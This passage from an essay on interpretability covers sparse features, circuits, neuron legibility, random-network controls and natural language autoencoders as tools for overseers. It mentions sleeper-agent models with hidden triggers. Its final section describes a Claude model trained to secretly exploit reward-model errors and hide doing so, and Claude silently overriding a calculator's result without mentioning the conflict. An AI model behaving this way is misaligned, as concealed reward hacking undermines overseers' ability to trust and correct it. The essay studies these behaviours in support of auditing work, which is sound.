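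This matters most for safety, where overseers are often looking for the rare case. Researchers have trained models, known as sleeper agents, to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, an explanation that ignores it will still be 99.9999% accurate on average. Yip and colleagues argue that when an explanation treats a block of neurons as a black box, the unexplained part can do many different things, which makes it harder to detect abnormal behaviour or guarantee that there won't be any.

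Assuming the worst about everything unexplained would avoid this mistake, but that assumption made the guarantees of Gross and colleagues collapse. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates would probably extend to larger models but would bring back the risk of missing something rare.

Whether an idealisation is acceptable depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose the benefits model follows the formula 2m + 3md for nearly everyone but rejects all applicants under 18, who make up one in 5,000 applicants. The head of the office can safely use the formula to estimate how many rejections to expect next month. A 17-year-old who relies on it will send in a missing document for nothing, and an auditor who relies on it to check for age discrimination will approve a model that discriminates. The formula would serve all three if the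 developer added that she had tested it only on adults.

### Learning a machine's concepts

So far the explanations have used ideas that somebody already had, even if researchers took some time to see that they applied. A model might also rely on concepts that no person has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model uses it and people could never understand it, however good the explanation. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability can't make that model intelligible to anyone.

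Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism, and present it as a conjecture with a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either, though they think the field depends on at least the weak one.

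Chess provides some evidence. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguished its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept patterns that were unusual in human games and that a less advanced version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that called for these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new positions. All four did better after studying the moves.

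The grandmasters learned something they could use in positions they hadn't seen, without anyone giving them a definition. By Strevens's standard, this counts towards a grasp of the concepts, because they recognised new instances without help. But the sample was only four players, and some of the improvement might have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The researchers had also already dropped any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, which made a positive result more likely. The study is evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but it doesn't show how many of a model's concepts people can learn.

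The players also brought decades of experience, which most overseers won't have. Still, the official could try to learn feature F the same way, by reading a stack of applications, guessing how active the feature was on each, and comparing her guesses with the developer's log. If her guesses about new applications became accurate, she would have begun to grasp F, even if nobody had found a good name for it.

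## Circuits and neurons, and whether readable parts make an understood model

Even if the official learned to recognise feature F and the millions of other features, she might still be unable to say what the model would recommend for a new applicant, because a recommendation depends on how the features act together. Some of the strongest interpretability findings are about such combinations, called circuits. Others are about single neurons, which several teams now find much easier to read than most researchers expected.

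### A circuit that chooses a name

Kevin Wang and colleagues published one of the best-known circuits in a language model in 2022. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name. Others stop the circuit's final heads from attending to it, so the final heads copy the other name to the output.

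To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the other heads with averages, and the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name. They also found that when they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little until then took over much of the copying.

The algorithm is easy to understand. It finds the names, drops the repeated one and gives the other. People can also use it to predict correctly what the model would say in some other cases, such as if Mary gave the drink. Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested a harder case in 2024 by repeating both names, as in "Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to". The algorithm should fail here because it has no unrepeated name to give. GPT-2 still did well, using the same heads with some extra connections, so a person who relied on the algorithm would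 have wrongly predicted that the model would fail.

Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for the sentences on which the circuit did worst. Some were ordinary examples of the original task, yet the circuit's output on them differed greatly from the model's. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that scores like the 87% also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. The circuit is still a real discovery about GPT-2, but its average score made it look more complete than it was.

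### Building an attribution graph

Wang and colleagues worked out their circuit by hand for one kind of sentence. In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a more general method, which produces an attribution graph for whatever short prompt a researcher chooses. It has five steps:

1. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few features at a time from a very long list. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
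2. They put these features in place of the neurons, which gives them a replacement model.
3. They run the original model on the chosen prompt and correct the replacement until it matches. To do this, they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier position. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce what the neurons did.
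4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, a contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by a number that stays constant for that prompt.
5. They delete the features with little influence and group similar ones under a shared label.

The corrections in the third step are large. For an 18-layer research model, the best uncorrected replacement predicted the same next fragment as the original only about half the time. The corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's on the chosen prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are the right ones.

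Suppose the neurons in one layer add 10 to a number in the model's running list, and the features account for 7 of that 10. The error term supplies the other 3. The graph shows how this 3 affects later steps, but not what produced it or what it represents. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error terms, the graph explains very little about that answer, even though every number in it is correct.

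### From Dallas to Austin

Interventions on the original model give better evidence, as in the Dallas example. The graph for that prompt contains a group of Texas features and a second group that the words "capital" and "state" activate. The second group makes the names of capitals in general more likely, and the two groups together make "Austin" more likely.

If this is right, replacing the Texas features with those of another place should change the answer to that place's capital, as the swap with California did. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features from prompts about other places while running the original model. The model output "Atlanta" with Georgia's features and "Constantinople" with those of the Byzantine Empire. Some swaps required a stronger intervention than others, but the graph still correctly predicted their effect for several places it did not include.

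The same graph shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to have partly remembered the answer as well as working it out in two steps. For a small Texas town rarely mentioned with Austin, the shortcut might be weak or missing, and the model would have to depend on the two steps. The Dallas graph covers only one prompt, so it can't show whether this happens, which matters for predicting the model's other answers.

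Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show what the method can do when it works. An overseer investigating a particular incident has to study the prompt involved, even if the method gives little insight into it.

The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, because the third step copies them from the original model. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could show that information about "Mary" reached the end of the sentence, but not why the heads attended to "Mary" rather than "John". The GPT-2 circuit does explain this. Anthropic began extending the method to attention later in 2025.

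For now, the graphs are intelligible mainly to people who can examine the features behind each box and test them on the model. Even when a finished graph has only a dozen labelled boxes and looks easy to follow, the researchers chose the groups and wrote the labels, and an outsider cannot easily check whether another grouping would have led to a different explanation.

### The same steps in ordinary neurons

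Researchers can also trace circuits without a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of a sparse autoencoder's features, meaning they can account for the same behaviour with no more parts.

Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model used a singular or plural verb. When they repeated the test with cities, states and capitals, they found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

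Using neurons removes the error that comes from replacing part of the model with a transcoder, which is an imperfect copy. But a hundred neurons without labels would still mean nothing to most overseers. Whether they can use such a circuit depends on whether someone can say what each neuron does.

### The case for clean neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons for everything it has to represent uses the same neuron for unrelated things that rarely interfere with each other. The combinations would then be more or less arbitrary, and nobody could make sense of a neuron without first separating the network's overlapping representations.

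Nick Cammarata helped establish this view while at OpenAI, but rejected it in October 2026, when he was at the interpretability company Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible as they stand. For example, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

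Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition explained the hard-to-interpret neurons, the smallest versions should have had neurons that responded to both cars and unrelated things. Instead, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

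Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models grow during training the way a tree grows branches. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things, but its training history connects them.

Neurons in recent models can activate strongly in either a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. From preliminary checks of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so the two figures don't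 show how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become.

Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If these count as one job, the neuron is clean, but a stricter judge could count three. The earlier worry about explanations that are easy to vary applies here, because a person can find a connection between most pairs of topics after seeing them together. Cammarata offers the score only as a rough guide and thinks its exact value matters less than why things share a neuron. Writing the description first and then using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text would be a better test.

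Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so neither was a disinterested judge.

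### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each fragment of text.

They first tested how many activations matter. For each fragment, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a description of a neuron can leave out its weaker activations and still cover most of the neuron's influence on ordinary text.

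AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each in English. To see whether the descriptions were any good, Tigges and colleagues gave them to another model, the judge, and set three main tests:

| Test | What the description had to make possible | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
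| Simulation | Estimate the neuron's activation on each fragment | 73% of the repairable damage repaired | The most that could be repaired |
| Input synthesis | Write a passage that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than any in the corpus | A corpus of 10 billion fragments |

The comparison in the first test is easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to the Titanic will have little trouble telling a passage about the ship from a random passage about tax or football. Telling the Titanic passage from one about the Lusitania would be harder and would better test the description's precision.

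Simulation is more demanding because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted the activations the judge had estimated from the description. Suppose removing the neuron adds 10 units of error, of which at most 8 can be repaired. A score of 73% would then mean the estimated activations repaired about 6 of those 8. The result applies only to strong activations, and the descriptions are less reliable for weaker ones.

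Input synthesis gives the most impressive result. Someone with only a vague label such as "ships" could hardly write a passage that activated the neuron more strongly than any of the 10 billion fragments in a corpus. The new passage answers a what-if question by showing which text would activate the neuron if someone wrote it. By Strevens's standard, the judge's skill at detection would also be a sign that it grasped what the neuron stands for.

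But the judge is a language model, so these tests show that the descriptions contain useful information but leave open de Regt's question of whether an overseer can use it. Most of the tests also involve predicting a neuron's activation from text, whereas an overseer usually wants to predict the model's output. In the benefits office, an official with a good description could say which applications would activate a neuron without knowing whether that activation counts for or against the applicant.

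Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrate on this second half, looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

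In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to that fact. Their findings support Cammarata's main claim about single neurons but also show that one neuron rarely accounts for a model's knowledge.

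### More neurons in larger models

Sparsity is a share, and a small share of a very large model can still be a lot of neurons. The research group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each fragment if their loss was to rise by no more than the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues had found. In all four families of conventional models, which have no separate experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose all the same:

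| Family | Smallest and largest model, by number of weights | Neurons needed per fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 600 million and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a person who took one minute to read each of the 286,000 would need nearly 4,800 hours to get through a single fragment. But most of those neurons may be irrelevant to an overseer's question. Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred to control the choice of a verb. Someone still has to find the right neurons first, and they may be different for the next question.

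The same group also questions the 7.8% figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every fragment. Counting this shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. This is still sparse, so the correction weakens the finding but does not overturn it.

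In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University describes and disputes an older argument that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do, until people can no longer use them. The rising number of neurons is some evidence that explanations must become more complex. It is weaker evidence that people will be unable to use them, because a good explanation can group thousands of neurons under one idea, just as the explanation of addition modulo 113 described 433 neurons with a few frequencies.

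### Familiar text and the figure of 0.01%

How clean a neuron looks also depends on the text researchers show it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers took up interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They should therefore test neuron descriptions on unfamiliar text, such as gibberish, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and messages designed to get round its safety training. A neuron might have one job on encyclopedia articles and another on an attempt to make the model help with a crime.

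The same post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Many readable neurons would fail this check. A reader can already see that a passage is about the Titanic, so learning that the Titanic neuron is active adds nothing. The label becomes useful when the activation is surprising, for example if the neuron were strongly active on a company's annual report. Descriptions that work only on typical text will be least dependable in these cases.

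*Media Monitor* reports that Potts considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

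This is compatible with 90% of neuron poles having one main job, because the figures measure different things. Hilton could be right about the model even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron. From the numbers above, the largest Gemma 3 model has roughly 1.3 million neurons, which makes about 850 billion pairs. Even if only one pair in a thousand interacted in a way that mattered, a description of every neuron would leave about 850 million interactions unexplained, not counting attention or groups of three.

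Neither figure is a precise measurement. Cammarata's depends on where one job ends and another begins, and there is no agreed unit for counting how much of a model people understand. Hilton's is best read as a judgement that the field has hardly started, which is reasonable given the mixed results of attribution graphs. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata has accepted some of the criticism, saying that the good news has limits and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

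### From the parts to the whole

Researchers hope to understand a whole model by reading its parts. A model's behaviour depends only on its parts and their connections, but the microprocessor is a reason not to assume that descriptions of the parts are easy to combine into an understanding of the whole, since engineers understood its transistors perfectly. Neurons may be a better starting point than transistors, because a neuron for missing documents is obviously relevant to the task. Combining the descriptions would still be difficult, as two very small models show.

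Suppose two versions of the benefits model each have two neurons that matter. In both, the first neuron gives m = 1 when a document is missing, and the second gives t = 1 when the applicant has moved twice in the past year. Each neuron has one job and an accurate description. Both models recommend rejection if the score is above 2, but they compute it differently:

first model: score = 2m + 2t

second model: score = m + 3t

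For an applicant who has moved twice and left out his payslip, both models give a score of 4 and recommend rejection. If he sends the payslip, the first model's score drops to 2 and it recommends approval. The second model's score drops only to 3, so it still recommends rejection. An official who had only the neuron descriptions, which are the same for both models, couldn't tell him whether to send it.

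Looking at the weights too would solve her problem in a model with two neurons. In a real model, the connections vastly outnumber the neurons, and some parts multiply one another's effects, so one part's contribution can depend on several others. Circuit research tries to read the connections as well as the neurons, and it has so far succeeded only for particular tasks and prompts.

Parallel mechanisms make it harder to tell which parts of a model matter. Suppose a model computes a score of 3a + 3b and recommends rejection when the score is above 2, and both a and b are 1. If a developer suppresses only a or only b, the score is 3 and the model still recommends rejection. She might conclude that neither matters, although suppressing both changes the recommendation. GPT-2's spare heads can mislead a researcher in this way. To avoid the mistake, the researcher would have to test combinations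 of parts, and even 20 parts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Two parts of a model can also do together what neither does alone. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the sum and another that finds its last digit. If the first path put the answer between 88 and 97, the last digit 5 would leave only 95. A researcher could describe both paths correctly and still not realise that the model can add, unless they saw how the results combine.

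The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook made a similar point about explainable AI in 2024. They criticised researchers' divide-and-conquer strategy, which explains separate pieces of a system but not how the trained system works as a whole. They argued that society needs this functional understanding, partly for safety. They proposed that AI researchers coordinate their methods as biologists do, so that experiments on the parts help explain how the whole is organised.

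An accurate description of a part doesn't always reveal its function. In 1603 the anatomist Fabricius published a careful description of the valves in veins, which he thought stopped blood from collecting in the limbs. His student William Harvey later argued that blood circulates, and that the valves let it flow only towards the heart. Fabricius couldn't know what the valves were for without the idea of circulation. The catalogue of neurons that Goodfire has begun could likewise be accurate, but researchers might still need an idea of that kind to understand the model.

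AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and treats the search for mechanisms as a mistake. It points out that AI models are complex systems, which have properties that their parts lack. That is right, but it doesn't follow that nobody can understand the whole. No single molecule has a pressure, yet physicists understand the pressure of a gas very well in terms of molecules. The argument does show that a model may need a description at a higher level than its neurons, which is close to what Kästner and Crook ask for.

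Researchers don't yet agree on what the units of that description would be. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) concludes in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that deciding which components belong to a circuit is a central problem rather than a detail to settle later. Unlike a heart, a circuit has no visible boundary. In GPT-2, for example, it isn't obvious whether the spare heads belong to the circuit for names, since they do little until other heads fail.

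Kästner and Crook's demand is too strong for some of an overseer's tasks. A doctor can treat a broken arm without understanding the whole body, and the applicant only needs to know how one model would respond to one payslip. A few readable neurons and a well-tested circuit may be enough to answer a question that narrow. An auditor who has to certify that the model never uses an applicant's district needs to know more, because any part of the model could be using it.

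Readable neurons can still help the auditor search. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. If the auditor found a neuron that represented the district and raised the score, she would have good grounds to refuse the certificate. But failing to find one would not rule out that the model was working out the district from a dozen neurons for street names, schools and bus routes, each with an accurate description.

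## Explanations that only seem to give understanding

An auditor who reads a dozen accurate neuron descriptions may feel that she understands the model. The feeling is often right, but people also have it when they understand very little.

The philosopher Carl Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding partly because, as he warned in 1966, an explanation may "give the questioner a sense of having attained some understanding" and still be inadequate for science (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that understanding can have a psychological side without being subjective. Knowledge has one too, since a person can't know something without believing it, yet few people think knowledge is a matter of opinion.

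J. D. Trout renewed the attack in 2002, arguing that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is correct, because two well-known biases help produce it. People tend to be overconfident, and once they know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. De Regt agreed that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A student can answer every exam question correctly and still leave convinced she has failed. But the feeling's unreliability doesn't count against understanding in de Regt's sense, which depends on what a person can do with a theory.

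### Zips and helicopters

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how much people overestimate their understanding. They asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The students then wrote the fullest explanation they could of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and rated themselves a third time. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

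General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. The drop was much smaller when people rated their knowledge of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and there was hardly any for procedures or film plots. People overrated their understanding of devices most when many parts were visible and few were hidden. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out while looking at a device for something they already know.

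Interpretability makes hidden parts of a model visible, so it may also lead overseers to overestimate their understanding. A researcher who reads attribution graphs every day may judge her own understanding better than a student judges his understanding of a zip, but most overseers don't have that experience. The experiment also suggests a simple precaution: overseers could explain a finding in their own words, or answer a new question about it, before they rely on it.

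### A dead salmon in a scanner

A method can mislead even an expert who isn't fooled by a feeling of understanding. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Such an analysis tests thousands of small regions separately. If each test gives a false alarm once in 1,000 tries, testing 60,000 regions will produce about 60 false alarms. Bennett and colleagues had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

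Maxime Méloux and colleagues apply the lesson to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any method that finds a learned mechanism in it is wrong. Yet most of the field's methods have produced plausible explanations of such networks, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and the complex mappings that Sutter and colleagues used to match algorithms to networks. Maps of the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier can also look just as sensible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights.

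In one demonstration, the researchers randomised BERT, an older language model from Google, and trained a probe on its activations to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than guessing because "dreadful" and "wonderful" enter the network as different numbers, and random layers don't erase the difference. It was therefore using information in the text rather than anything BERT had learned.

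The remedy is to run the same method on many random networks and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks, and k is the number of them on which the method scores at least as well as it does on the trained network. If B is 100 and k is 0, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is good evidence that training made a difference. If k is 9, p is about 0.1, which is weak evidence.

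When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but they could not statistically distinguish any layer from the random networks. This probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned anything about opinions, though BERT may have done so. The test can also give a positive result, as it did with a small language model called Pythia-160m. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The names' initial numbers already carried some of this information, but by the last layers the trained model clearly beat versions with random layers.

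### Good descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by how well a language model can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature.

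In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where a word entered the network as different random numbers each time it appeared.

The features themselves differed, however. In the random networks, a feature tended to respond to only one or a few words, so it was easy to describe and its activations were easy to predict. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The descriptions of the random networks' features could therefore be true, but they described the text more than anything the networks had learned.

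Heap and colleagues conclude that the score is useful but insufficient. They don't claim that the features of trained models are meaningless, and the gap between trained and random versions was wider in their smaller models. Earlier researchers had found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. If a developer's feature descriptions get a high average score, that score by itself gives an overseer no evidence that the descriptions reveal what the model learned in training.

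### Thousands of explanations for one network

Comparing a network with random ones can't settle which of several explanations is right. Méloux and colleagues had studied this problem earlier, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a task a single neuron can't do. The network had only two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, so they could try every possible circuit.

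They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time after they removed the rest of the network. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a simple logical operation, such as "at least one input is 1", that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms, and found that both could be matched to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

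Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference would matter to someone repairing the network but not to someone predicting its answers. The first task also has only four possible combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, so wrong explanations have few chances to fail. Language models have far more varied inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different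 from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models must show why.

They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and having both causes no problems. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. This view is reasonable when the explanations give the same answer to every question the user will ask. But researchers only know that these circuits agree on the questions they have tested, and an overseer may ask one they haven't tested.

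Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so there are two equally simple explanations, and both are incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Adding tests of this kind can rule out explanations that have fit perfectly so far, and can never add new ones. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues think that until researchers find some that do, they should report all the explanations that fit, not just one.

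### Activations in fluent English

Natural language autoencoders are a harder case than circuits, because anyone can read the English passages they produce, while circuits look technical enough to make a reader cautious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the model that writes a passage the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from it the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, in the place where the numbers representing a word would normally go. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbaliser for passages that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

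They measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

share = 1 − E / V

The share of variance explained is 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, and V is the average squared distance between the original activations and their mean. If E is 3 and V is 10, the share is 0.7. The versions for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

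This formula does not reward the verbaliser for writing true sentences, or even readable ones. The readable English comes from an earlier stage, in which the verbaliser learns to imitate summaries of texts. Claude wrote these summaries after the researchers asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser from straying too far from that style. So when a passage sounds like a report of a thought, this is partly because the researchers trained the verbaliser on such writing.

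Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a passage contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can also do this. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks about "the man drinking a martini", and everyone knows who is meant even though the man's glass contains water. Suppose a verbaliser in the benefits office wrote, "The applicant is hiding why he moved." The reconstructor might rebuild the activation accurately because the passage mentions an applicant and a move, whether or not the model represented anything about hiding, but a caseworker would probably remember the claim that the applicant was hiding something.

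Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found evidence for this distinction. Given a passage, the system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the system could get from activation to text and back, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes also classified the same activations better.

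*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more direct test, in which researchers began training a natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. The autoencoder recovered 0.68 of the variation, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true. For the normally trained version, only 7.6% were true, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

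One likely explanation is that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. When the researchers trained another version on only the last paragraph of the normal summaries, which deals with the end of the text, it recovered 0.67. They used one small model and relatively little training data, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more truthful than theirs but its reconstructions were less accurate, which also suggests that reconstruction accuracy is a poor measure of truthfulness.

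### What the passages got right and wrong

Even so, natural language autoencoders have helped people find things out. In their most demanding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about a study of 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Haiku then learned to exploit most of these supposed errors, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

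AI agents investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors, not just that it liked chocolate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the natural language autoencoder's passages did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, and they did not help agents who could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents.

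The passages also contain many errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were true, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details were. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser might name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the passages for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby points in the text, because recurring claims were more often true.

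These error rates cover only claims that someone can check against the text. Overseers most want to rely on claims about what the model suspects or intends, but nobody can check those against the text, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. When a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The passages suggested that Claude had used an answer it had already worked out. An attribution graph supported this, because the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did. In another case, faulty training data confirmed the suspicion that Claude was treating an English-speaking user as Russian.

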